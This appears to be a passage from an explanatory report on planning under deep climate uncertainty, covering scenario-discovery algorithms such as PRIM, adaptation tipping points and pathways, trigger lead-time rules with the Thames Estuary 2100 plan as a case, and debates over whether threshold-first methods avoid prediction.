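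Widening the box usually takes in more failures but also more successes, so coverage rises and density falls. An analyst can often improve one fraction without reducing the other much by adding a condition ("and the pipes leak more than expected") or a second box, but the description gets longer. Ter Horst and colleagues cite Schwartz's (1997) advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties.

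There is no agreed measure of how easy a description is to understand, so analysts count its boxes and the factors those boxes limit. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, says that no all-purpose formula can combine the three aims, so his software offers the user many boxes to choose from.

### An American renewable energy target

Bryant and Lempert tried the method on a proposal that the United States should get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know when the policy would be unacceptably expensive. They used an existing simulation model to calculate the policy's cost in 882 futures, which differed in nine factors, including the cost of producing biofuel, the amount of biofuel produced per ton of plant material, the supply of cheap biomass, and how drivers respond to fuel prices.

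EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the package that ter Horst and colleagues call the most widely used, repeats the analysis on the original data. Its scores differ slightly from the published ones because the software peels by a different rule, but the tutorial reports that the conclusions are the same. The policy was too expensive in 89 of the 882 futures, about 10%. PRIM's sequence of boxes included these:

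| Box | Factors limited | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box, at the end of the peeling | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Box the analyst chose | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| The same box without its limit on biofuel production cost | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The analyst dropped the production-cost limit after two checks. The first repeated the search on ten resampled versions of the table. Three factors appeared in the box every time, production cost appeared nine times, and biofuel yield and the sale of surplus electricity appeared twice each. The second estimated how easily each limit could have arisen by chance. The p-value was 0.16 for production cost, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and below 0.00001 for the other three. Bryant calls such tests "quasi" statistical, which is apt because PRIM has already searched the same data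 for the limits that look best.

The three remaining factors form a scenario that a legislator could follow. The policy costs too much when cheap biomass is scarce (under about 756 million tons, in a range from 450 to 1,000), the fallback supply is expensive (over $150 a ton, in a range from $90 to $200), and drivers hardly cut their fuel use as prices rise. Biofuel production cost, which people writing scenarios by hand might have picked as a main factor, added little to the explanation.

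PRIM found no second scenario among the 21 failures outside the box. When it searched the remaining 787 runs, its best candidate scored 0.35, below the required 0.8. About a quarter of the expensive futures therefore have no short explanation, and a policymaker who guarded only against the three conditions would still be exposed to them.

### The Colorado River

Water managers in the American West applied the same approach on a much larger scale. As flows in the Colorado River fell and demand grew, managers and modellers began a study to understand the system and consider their options, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *A New Generation of Water Planners Confronts Change Along the Colorado River* (2016). The study looked fifty years ahead, and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the river's largest dams, published the results in December 2012.

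RAND joined the study team in January 2012 to help find the main vulnerabilities. Its researchers looked for the streamflow and drought conditions that could leave the basin unable to meet its water delivery objectives. They then built a computer tool for assembling options into "portfolios", each representing a different strategy, and evaluated the portfolios in thousands of futures.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *System Reliability Analysis* (2012) examines how the portfolios affect electric power, flood control, water quality and recreation, as well as water deliveries. A portfolio that keeps cities supplied may not help a power station, and a single pass or fail for the whole basin would not have shown this.

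Officials could use the results to distinguish measures that helped in almost any future from those whose value depended on which future occurred. According to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012), urban conservation, agricultural conservation and desalination of groundwater consistently improved the system. Ocean desalination, watershed management and storing water underground involved more of a trade-off, and could play a part in futures that call for more investment. RAND, describing its own work, presented the study as a technical foundation for later talks on a robust, adaptive strategy. The parties still had to negotiate who would conserve how much.

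### Slanted boundaries

PRIM limits one factor at a time, so the sides of its boxes run parallel to the axes of the chart. In many systems, though, the boundary between success and failure is slanted, because a change in one condition can make up for a change in another.

If the town that draws its water from a river takes no action, its supply fails when the change in rainfall, p, is below −0.05 + 0.025T, where T is the warming in degrees. Suppose the engineers sample evenly from no warming to 4 °C, and from 10% less rain to 10% more. The failures then fill exactly half of the chart, below a line that slopes upwards. The simplest box, "less rain than today", has a coverage and a density of 87.5%. It wrongly includes a future with no warming and 3% less rain, in which the flow is 0.94 and the town has enough water. It also leaves out a future with 4 °C of warming and 3% more rain, in which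 the flow is 0.86 and the town runs short. Adding the condition "and more than 2 °C of warming" raises the density to 100% but cuts the coverage to 50%. More boxes would follow the line more closely, in steps, but the description would be harder to understand.

One remedy is to rotate the axes. PCA-PRIM, a variant that Dalal and colleagues published in 2013, first uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. PRIM then peels along those directions. For the town, the ideal new axis would be p − 0.025T. Supply fails exactly when this value is below −0.05, so a single limit separates the failures from the successes.

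This works well for the town because the new axis has a plain meaning. The river's flow is 1 + 2(p − 0.025T), so the rule is simply that the flow is under 0.90, and an engineer could have got the same result by adding a column for flow to the table. With nine factors, the new axis may be a weighted sum of economic growth, fuel price and investment risk, which few people could check against their own experience. PCA-PRIM also works poorly with categories, and it rotates the whole chart by one angle, which doesn't help if the boundary's slope varies from place to place.

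Classification and Regression Trees (CART), an older technique, splits the runs in two at the value of one factor that best separates failures from successes, then repeats this on each part. It needs little input from the analyst and divides the entire table, but it tends to produce many boxes. On the data from the renewable energy study it produced eight, the best of which had 61% coverage and 64% density. Its splits also run parallel to the axes.

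Ter Horst and colleagues tested HHCART(D), a newer kind of tree that can split along slanted lines. They scattered 10,000 points over each of two shapes with known boundaries, a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees and a barbell made of two discs joined by a bar. They blurred the edges because, in a real model, random weather can make a plan pass in one run and fail in another under the same climate.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions in the description | Coverage | Density |
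|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

HHCART(D) didn't find the four slanted lines that would have described the rectangle perfectly, because it chooses each split for its immediate benefit and only from a limited set of directions. For the barbell, it produced a single region defined by four inequalities, each involving both factors. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice.

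HHCART(D) scored slightly better than PRIM on the rectangle in both respects, so the verdict against it rests on simplicity, which ter Horst and colleagues agree nobody has a good way to measure. They also chose PRIM's boxes by hand, used only two shapes with two factors each, and left PCA-PRIM out of the scored comparison, although it was built for problems like the tilted rectangle. The result is good evidence against this kind of tree, but it is weak evidence about rotated boxes.

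Some researchers have replaced boxes with logistic regression, which fits a formula for the chance of failure. *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, a set of university course notes from CEVE 421/521, lists the method's assumption of a straight boundary as its weakness. That assumption is correct for the town. Ter Horst and colleagues think it is still unclear how logistic regression compares with PRIM.

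### How the sample shapes the box

A box's scores depend on which futures the analyst samples. For the town, "less rain than today" has a density of 87.5% when the engineers sample warming from 0 to 4 °C. With the same river and plan, the density is 75% if they stop at 2 °C and 100% if they sample only from 2 to 4 °C. If they use the town's ten climate projections instead of an even spread, the box contains two runs, both failures, and misses two other failures, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 50%. In 2009 Bryant listed the design of the sample, and how it affects a scenario's significance, among the questions that still needed theoretical work.

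A small sample also makes the box unstable. When only a few dozen runs fail, moving two or three of them can shift a limit or bring in a different factor, as when biofuel yield appeared in some of the resampled tables but not others. To address this, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) ran PRIM many times on randomly altered versions of the same data and combined the results. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a set of slides from the DMDU Society, the field's professional society, describes another method. It uses an evolutionary search to find boxes that do well on coverage, density and simplicity together, and rejects any box with a limit that could easily be due to chance.

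Other researchers obtain more data. *REDS* (2019) proposes training a fast statistical stand-in for the model on the existing runs, using it to label many more futures as failures or successes, and then searching the larger table. In tests on simulations of an electricity grid and on 32 mathematical functions, this gave significantly better scenarios than conventional methods. Mistakes in the stand-in carry over into the box, so analysts should run the real model on some of the new futures, especially those near the edges. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, which applies scenario discovery to green city design and stress, describes running the model itself on new futures in the regions where more data would help most.

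### Density and probability

A density of 75% describes only the runs that the analyst chose to make, like the count of failures in the Inland Empire study. The chance of failure if the box's conditions come about could be higher or lower than 75%, because the failures may cluster in a corner of the box that is much more or much less likely than the rest.

Even if she treats the density as a rate, she still needs the probability of the box itself. In the example of 1,000 runs, the plan fails in 75% of the runs inside the box and in 80 of the 840 outside it, or 9.5%. If one group of experts puts the chance of the box's conditions at 10%, the chance of failure is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.095, or about 16%. If another group puts it at 40%, the chance of failure is about 36%. She can't learn from the table of runs which group is right, but the groups now disagree only about how likely a few named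 conditions are, and she can compare each group's answer with the break-even probability for a different plan.

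## Adaptation tipping points, triggers and pathways

A planner who knows the conditions under which a plan fails still doesn't know when they will arrive. If they are forty years away, it may be better to wait, provided she will notice them coming and has a response ready. Adaptation pathways are adaptive plans that combine waiting with monitoring and prepared responses.

### How long a policy can last

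Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, looked for adaptation tipping points in three parts of Dutch water management: flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. An adaptation tipping point is the amount of change at which a current policy stops meeting its objectives. The researchers asked which existing policies would fail first and when that might happen, whereas a top-down study would have asked what the climate and the sea will be like in 2100.

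Kwadijk and colleagues found that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the freshwater supply in the west of the Netherlands than to cause flooding. Seawater travels further up a river when the sea is higher and the river's flow is low, so it can reach freshwater intakes while the dikes are still high enough to prevent flooding.

The date of failure, unlike the tipping point, depends on climate projections. Analysts therefore give a range of dates, from the earliest under the fastest change they consider credible to the latest under the slowest. Suppose the flow of the river that supplies the town, now 1.00, falls by 0.005 a year in the fastest future and by 0.002 a year in the slowest.

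| Option in use | Works down to a flow of | Earliest failure | Latest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.90 | In 20 years | In 50 years |
| Storage | 0.80 | In 40 years | In 100 years |
| Recycling | 0.70 | In 60 years | In 150 years |

The council can tell that it has about twenty years before the town runs short, even if nobody knows which rate is right. But that estimate is only as reliable as the engineers' judgement of the fastest credible rate, and growth in the town's demand would bring every date forward.

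### Mapping the options

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) builds a full planning method around these dates. Planners start by describing the system, its objectives and the main uncertainties, then simulate it to find where it would fall short. They list actions that could close the gap and estimate when each one would reach its own tipping point. They drop the actions that don't work, arrange the rest into sequences, or pathways, and choose one or more to follow.

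Planners then prepare further actions to keep the chosen pathway on course, and decide what to monitor. The finished plan covers what to do now, which options to keep open, and which observations should lead to the next decision.

In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) compare the usual pathways diagram to a metro map. Time or the amount of change runs along one axis, and each action is a line that ends at its tipping point. Planners can switch to another action at a transfer point. A line that ends with no transfer to another action is a dead end.

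The town's map has two main routes. It can move from no action to storage and later to recycling, or it can go straight to recycling. If the council sells the only suitable site for the recycling plant, the town will have no option to move to after storage.

Being able to switch pathways later also affects the costs. When the town could choose only once, storage was cheaper than recycling only if r, the probability of a climate that requires recycling, was below 20%. If the town can build storage now for 10 and add recycling for 30 when it needs to, the expected cost of starting with storage is 10 + 30r. This is less than building the recycling plant at once if r is below two-thirds.

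Starting small therefore makes sense over a much wider range of beliefs about the climate. But a town that ends up needing both pays 40 instead of 30. The calculation also assumes that the recycling plant is ready before the storage fails.

### Signposts and triggers

To have the plant ready in time, the town needs to monitor a signpost, which is a quantity such as the river's average flow over the past ten years. A trigger is a value of that quantity, set in advance, at which a prepared action begins. The town might start building the recycling plant when average flow drops to 0.85, before it reaches the adaptation tipping point of 0.80, where storage no longer keeps the town supplied.

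Some planners add a warning that the trigger is approaching. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, calls this warning a signal. The trigger then starts the process of changing to another pathway before the harm occurs.

A trigger can start a smaller step than construction, such as a study. According to the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions, the Californian city of Pacific Grove included such a trigger in a draft plan for its coast. If the sea at the Monterey tide gauge averaged more than three inches above a set baseline for a year, anyone responsible for a site in a potentially hazardous area would need a study of the hazards there. A study costs much less than moving a building, so the city can set the trigger low.

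### The lead-time rule

The lead time is the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect, and it determines how far the trigger has to be from the threshold. If a quantity rises by v each year and the action takes L years, the quantity rises by v × L while people are still planning and building. The action is ready in time only if

trigger = threshold − v × L

For a quantity that falls, such as the town's river flow, the trigger lies above the tipping point instead of below it. If flow drops by 0.005 a year and the recycling plant takes ten years to build, the trigger is 0.80 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.85.

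Suppose a sea wall no longer meets its standard once the sea is 500 millimetres higher than today, and replacing it takes thirty years. The first two rates below come from the tide gauge at Southend, at the mouth of the Thames, and the third is invented.

| Rate of sea-level rise | Rise during the lead time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 mm a year (average for 1911–2018) | 42 mm | 458 mm |
| 3.6 mm a year (average for 1990–2018) | 108 mm | 392 mm |
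| 10 mm a year | 300 mm | 200 mm |

If the planners set the trigger at 392 millimetres and the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year from there, it reaches the threshold in less than eleven years, nineteen years before the new wall is ready.

Some quantities multiply instead of rising steadily. If one doubles every D months and the action takes L months, it goes through L ÷ D doublings in the meantime and grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). The rule becomes

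trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(L/D)

Suppose a weed is spreading over a reservoir and will block the intake when it covers 40% of the surface. The utility needs six months to bring in equipment and clear it.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger (share of surface covered) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 10% |
| 2 months | 8 times | 5% |
| 1.5 months | 16 times | 2.5% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 0.6% |

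If the utility assumes that the weed doubles every two months, it acts when the weed covers 5% of the surface. If the weed actually doubles every month and a half, it blocks the intake six weeks before the equipment is ready. If the weed doubled every month, the utility would have to act while the patch was still too small for many people to notice.

Both rules contain a rate of change, so planners must forecast that rate to set a trigger, although they could find the threshold without a forecast. The forecast has to cover only the lead time, not the whole period to 2100. A utility that can act within a few months may be able to rely on recent measurements, but one that needs thirty years to build a barrier still depends on climate projections.

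### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind protects London and the land along the Thames down to the sea, an area with 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, published the plan with its partners in 2012.

London's flood defences combine walls and embankments along the river with the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in the east of the city that closes when a storm tide threatens to overtop the walls upstream. The barrier is high enough to hold back a storm tide with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year.

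As the sea rises, the Environment Agency has to close the barrier more often, which increases wear and leaves less time for maintenance. Brand and Haigh explain that the barrier stays reliable only if closures average no more than fifty a year, so that limit is a failure threshold. Raising the walls upstream delays reaching it, because the river can then carry higher tides without a closure.

The planners matched groups of options to different rises in the highest water levels. Better walls and changes to the existing barrier would be enough for smaller rises, but larger ones would need a new barrier or a permanent barrage. The planners tested the options against an extreme rise of 2.7 metres by 2100. They considered this very unlikely but wanted to be sure the early steps would not rule out a response to it.

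The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reviews the first ten years of monitoring. The agency tracks ten indicators. Sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences and the use of the barrier bear most directly on flooding. The others cover people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. If sea-level rise speeds up or slows down, the agency changes the dates for raising the defences but not the heights.

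The sea at Southend had risen about 15 centimetres since 1911, and the rise had accelerated. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but they vary so much that the agency couldn't rule out chance. The number of homes in the area had grown by 17% since 2009.

The agency reviews the indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten, as it explains in the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full revision came out in April 2023, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes:

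| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The new barrier was still due to be working in 2070, but the agency brought the decision forward by ten years to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also increased the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to 10 to 15 years. The planners had therefore underestimated lead times, and they also had to update their expectations about the sea.

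The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the alternatives were much closer, so the agency kept them all open, including flood storage and a new barrier at Gravesend Reach. It will reassess them by 2030.

In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the web page for its plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The same month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The officials expected closures to reach fifty a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to thirty years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

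If those figures are right, the lead-time rule means work would have to start between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 would be at least ten years late. The figures come from officials' private advice, and thirty years is the top of the range. In public, the agency said only that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier. A thirty-year lead time isn't implausible, though, since pressure for the present barrier followed the flood of 1953 and it went into operation in 1982.

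### Late and false alarms

The number of barrier closures is hard to use as a signpost because it varies so much. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* gives 4 closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that 50 of the 2010s closures fell in the exceptionally wet winter of 2013–14. The rest of the decade had about 24, far fewer than the 2000s.

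London's mayor called for a review of the flood plans after that winter, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014). The agency's limit is for a multi-year average, which one winter could not push high enough to reach it. With a single-year limit, the agency might have begun replacing the barrier after one bad winter.

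The agency also closes the barrier to keep the tide out when heavy rain has swollen the river, so the number of closures depends on rainfall and operating rules as well as on the sea. In *Before the flood*, Ivan Haigh says the barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if the closures for river flooding continued. He is fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped them, improved its forecasts and raised the defences in London. These changes could therefore postpone the tipping point by about two decades.

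The chance of a wrong alarm can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a coastal road now floods in one year out of ten on average, and the council wants to start moving it once the rate reaches three years in ten. Officials count the years with a flood in each ten-year period and start work when the count reaches a trigger. If floods in different years are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of each mistake:

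| Trigger | False alarm (rate is still 1 in 10) | Missed alarm (rate is already 3 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 flood years in 10 | 26% | 15% |
| 3 flood years in 10 | 7% | 38% |
| 4 flood years in 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 4 flood years in 20 | 13% | 11% |

With ten years of data, any change to the trigger that makes one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. Counting over twenty years makes both fairly unlikely, but it takes ten years longer, which leaves less time for building. Using an average also causes a delay. When a quantity rises steadily, its average over the past ten years equals its value five years ago, so planners who use that average as a trigger should add five years to the lead time.

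*Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* deals with the same trade-off. It estimates how soon a given number of floods above a set height is likely to occur within a monitoring period, and calculates the probability of acting too early or too late. For New Zealand, it projected that the first signals would appear in ten-year monitoring periods beginning in 2021, so councils needed to start planning almost immediately.

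The study also found that adaptation is more urgent in places where tides, rather than large storm surges, produce the highest water. Builders in stormy places have usually allowed for a big surge. Where the highest water is only slightly above an ordinary high tide, a small rise in sea level makes floods much more frequent.

A missed alarm also reduces the benefit of starting small, so most of the value of flexibility depends on the monitoring. Suppose the town builds storage, and its warning comes too late in a share m of the futures that require recycling. In those futures it has a shortage costing 100 and then builds the plant, so the expected cost is 10 + r × (30 + 100m). If m is 15%, storage is the better first step only while r is below 44%. If m is 38%, the limit is 29%, not far above the 20% that applied when the town could choose only once.

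### Ignored triggers and closed options

Critics can object that this approach assumes institutions will act when they reach a trigger. Today's officials set the triggers, but their successors must act on them and may have other priorities and smaller budgets. On the Thames, officials will have to commit at least £20 billion, and most of the benefit will come after they have left office.

The barrier's history doesn't settle whether this happens. Its designers expected it to last until 2030, the agency later said 2070, and officials now reportedly say 2050 to 2060. The dates could have changed this way whether the institution was honestly revising them as evidence arrived or putting off an expensive decision for as long as it could.

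Officials can also move the threshold. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* point out that people may accept changed conditions and adjust the policy's objectives, an option planners often overlook. This can be sensible if a standard costs more to keep than it is worth, but it can also be a way to avoid acting. The difference is easier to see if the plan names in advance who may change the objective and requires them to explain why.

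Early choices can also close off later ones. Better defences make a floodplain more attractive to build on, and each new home makes it more expensive to let the land flood or to move people away. The population of the Thames plan's area grew by 14% between 2009 and 2021. According to The Greenwich Wire, the agency has warned against ground-floor homes in planning applications near the barrier, and the local council now proposes taller buildings along a stretch of riverside long earmarked for redevelopment. To keep flood storage as an option until 2040, the agency needs undeveloped land, and the owners of that land have to wait while it decides.

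## Does starting from thresholds remove the need for prediction?

Stress tests, decision-scaling, RDM and adaptation pathways differ in detail, but their advocates give much the same reasons for beginning with the plan instead of the forecast. Written out as an argument, those reasons come to four premises:

1. Climate projections disagree about the very conditions that separate one option from another.
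2. Better models will not settle the disagreement before the choice is due.
3. Analysts can find the conditions in which a plan fails without knowing how likely those conditions are.
4. It is easier to judge whether a condition is above or below its break-even probability than to give a full distribution of future climates.

The conclusion is that planners should start from the decision and consult projections afterwards. This is a weaker claim than saying they can do without prediction, and critics often accept the weaker claim but reject the stronger one.

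### Where projections agree

The town's ten projections fit the premise that projections differ in ways that affect the decision. Their river flows range from 0.705 to 1.035, which spans the thresholds between doing nothing, building storage and building a recycling plant. All ten show the town warming, but that doesn't settle the choice, because extra rain can offset the effect of warming.

For sea level, projections to 2050 depend little on emissions. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gives a likely rise in the global average of 15 to 23 centimetres by 2050, compared with 1995–2014, if emissions fall very fast, and of 20 to 29 centimetres if they are very high. A port that needs its quay to last until 2050 can adjust those figures for local conditions and largely ignore the uncertainty about emissions. By 2100 the two ranges are 28 to 55 and 63 to 101 centimetres, which are too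 far apart to determine how high to build, but both still show a rise. Knowing the direction was enough for the Environment Agency to fix the heights of its future defences on the Thames and leave only the dates to be revised. Around parts of the northern Baltic, however, the sea is falling relative to the shore because the land is still rising after the last ice age.

A threshold-first analysis may be wasted effort where projections agree. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) accept this in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They think the predict-then-act approach uses less computing, and probably reassures decision-makers more, when science can set firm bounds on the problem or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

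A planner often cannot tell whether disagreement among projections matters until she knows where the threshold lies. The 39 projections for Boston's reservoirs differed a good deal, but nearly all of them fell on the safe side of the 95% threshold. So the premise was mostly false for Boston, which Brown and colleagues learned by starting from the threshold.

### What a better forecast is worth

Granger Morgan, an engineering and public policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, sees no way for scientists to understand and model the coupled processes of climate change well enough in time. He concludes that the two basic tasks are to devise robust, adaptive strategies and to persuade the large industrial nations to act early. According to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), the uncertainty that arises when modellers leave things out for lack of knowledge is irreducible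 in principle.

People's reactions to forecasts also make prediction harder. If governments cut emissions because of a projection of severe warming, the projection becomes less likely to come true. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, call such reflexive behaviour largely intractable for prediction.

None of this shows that better models are a poor investment. The town can put a price on one. Its ten projections, counted equally, gave chances of 60% for no action, 30% for storage and 10% for recycling, and storage was the best choice at an expected cost of 20. A perfect forecast, delivered before the town builds anything, would let it spend 0, 10 or 30 as required, which averages

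0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 6

The forecast would be worth up to 14, more than the storage itself costs.

A much cruder forecast would capture over half of that. Suppose a new model could predict whether the town will have to act, but not how much. In the 60% of cases where no action is needed, the town spends nothing. In the rest, the chance that it needs recycling is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. This is above the 20% break-even point, so the town builds the recycling plant for 30. Its average cost is 0.4 × 30 = 12, a saving of 8.

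The timing of a forecast matters as much as its quality. A forecast that arrives after the town has built its storage saves nothing on that decision. A forecast is also worth less if the town can adjust its plan later. When the town can build storage now and add recycling in time to prevent a shortage, its expected cost without a forecast is 13, so the perfect forecast is worth only 7. Flexibility partly substitutes for prediction, so research on prediction is more valuable for projects that are hard to alter once built, such as sea barriers.

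These sums treat shares of model runs as probabilities, which Brown and colleagues advise against, so they show only how one would value the research. They also assume that the research addresses the right question. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that modellers have to favour accuracy in some variables and ranges of values over others, and their choices may not match what a particular decision depends on. The town's response function suggests that research on regional rainfall would help the town more than a narrower estimate of warming, because rainfall accounts for most of the difference between its ten projections.

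Some leading advocates of threshold-first methods want climate models to be used more. In 2013, Christopher Weaver, Robert Lempert, Casey Brown and others argued that planners underuse the models because many people value them only for regional predictions. They wanted researchers to also use the models to generate scenarios and to learn how complex systems behave.

### Judgements inside the search for failure

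Analysts can calculate the town's failure lines from its river formula and its thresholds without knowing how likely any climate is. But they still have to decide which climates are worth testing, because every plan fails in some climate. No reservoir, for example, can supply a town indefinitely once its river stops flowing. Choosing which range of climates to test is a rough judgement of likelihood, because climates outside that range get no weight.

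The range also affects which danger looks most important. Suppose the town's engineers sample warming from 0 to 4 °C, which changes the river's flow by 0.20. If they sample rainfall from 10% less to 10% more, the flow changes by 0.40 and rainfall looks like the main problem. If they sample rainfall from 2% less to 2% more, the flow changes by only 0.08, and a statistical search will pick out warming instead. Helgeson notes that experts tend to give wider bounds to factors they are less sure of, which makes scenario discovery somewhat more likely to pick out those factors. Testing too few stressors can hide a danger in the same way.

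Later steps add further weights. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, say that robustness measures generally treat the scenarios as a distribution, which involves implicit assumptions about probability. They cite several studies in which changing the set of scenarios changed how robust the options appeared. A few scenarios written with stakeholders may cover only parts of the range, while a large random sample covers it evenly.

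Choosing a performance metric also involves value judgments. Helgeson describes a study of four linked reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River, in which Julianne Quinn and colleagues (2017) searched for operating rules that would serve hydropower, farming and flood protection for Hanoi. In one version, they scored each rule by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. This score gives bad years far more weight than an average would, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should. The researchers found that even subtle changes to the problem setup could produce a significantly different list of best rules.

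The system model can also be wrong. The town's formula assumes that each degree of warming removes 5% of today's flow. The table below keeps the same ten projections, counts them equally, and changes only that figure:

| Flow lost per degree of warming | No action | Storage | Recycling | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 20 | 30 | Storage |
| 6% | 50 | 20 | 40 | Storage |
| 7% | 60 | 40 | 40 | Storage and recycling tie |
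| 8% | 60 | 50 | 40 | Recycling |

At 8%, with unchanged rainfall, storage can withstand only 2.5 °C of warming instead of 4 °C. The hydrologists' error changes the decision even though the climate projections are the same.

One reply is that a top-down study would use the same river formula, so it would contain the same error plus those of the climate models. The engineers can also treat the doubtful figure as another stressor and vary it, as the analysts of the Upper Arun scheme did with construction costs. This helps if the figure is wrong, but not if the formula leaves out a process.

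Lempert and colleagues largely concede the charge of hidden judgement. They say their approach relies on subjective choices of models, ranges and candidate strategies, and is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act, because decision-makers must choose which futures to remain vulnerable to. But they think it gives analysts a better incentive. Analysts trying to find a plan's weaknesses have a reason to consider more futures, whereas those trying to reduce uncertainty may understate it or concentrate on the parts they can measure precisely. Lempert and colleagues want reviewers to ask which plausible models, values and strategies the analysts have neglected.

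That question is useful only if a reviewer has the skill and computing time to pursue it. An analyst who is rewarded for finding failures may also lead her audience to overestimate how common they are.

### Close calls and rare disasters

The town's recycling plant is a better first choice than storage if r, the probability of a climate that requires the plant, exceeds 20%. An expert who thinks r is between 2% and 12% can choose storage without a more precise estimate, which is why the fourth premise is attractive.

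Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, gives grounds for doubting that starting from thresholds avoids probability. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) explains that in the standard theory, a person regards one event as more probable than another if she would rather stake a prize on it. To turn these preferences into a number, she can divide all the possibilities into twenty equally probable pieces. If she finds the dry climate more probable than three pieces together but less probable than four, her probability for it is between 15% and 20%. Asking whether r is above 20% is one comparison of this kind. Anyone who can answer has begun to state a probability, though with the threshold she doesn't have to make the other comparisons.

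The planner may still need predictions when the options are nearly tied. How much this matters depends on why the choice is close. Choosing wrongly between storage and recycling costs the town 100 × |r − 0.20| on average. If everyone agrees that r is between 17% and 23%, nobody can say which option is better, but a mistake costs at most 3. If some experts put r at 5% and others at 60%, building recycling unnecessarily costs 15 by the first group's estimate and failing to build it costs 40 by the second's, so the town has to ask which group is right.

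Prediction is even harder for rare disasters. Suppose a remedy costs 10 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so its break-even probability is 1%. Estimates of 0.2% and 5% both sound small, but they imply expected losses of 2 and 50, so the remedy is worth its cost only if the second is right. Climate scientists have no record of forecasts that would let them tell such estimates apart, and knowing the threshold doesn't give them one.

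Broad climate states also make losses harder to assign, which Helgeson describes as the tradeoff for more credible probabilities. A state defined only as "too dry" for Boston's reservoirs includes climates in which reliability is 90% and climates in which it is 30%, so nobody can assign a single loss to it.

This affects the break-even probability. Recycling costs the town 20 more than storage, so it is worth buying when r is greater than 20 ÷ L, where L is the loss from a shortage. The break-even probability is 20% if the loss is 100, but 50% if most of the climates in that state would cause only mild shortages costing 40. To know which applies, the town needs some idea of how likely the different climates in that state are. Splitting the state into mild and severe shortages would give the town another probability to judge.

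### The dispute over probabilities

In its emissions report, the IPCC presented forty scenarios from six computer models and declined to call any of them more likely than another. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in *Nature*. *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) argues that anyone combating global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, two contributors to the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

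Supporters of assigning probabilities to scenarios feared that, without expert judgements, politicians would make their own estimates to suit their purposes. A planner who receives forty unweighted scenarios has to weight them somehow, and she may assume that the middle ones are the most likely. New and Hulme had already complained in *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios* that a single scenario with no probability attached was not particularly useful for studies of risk and adaptation.

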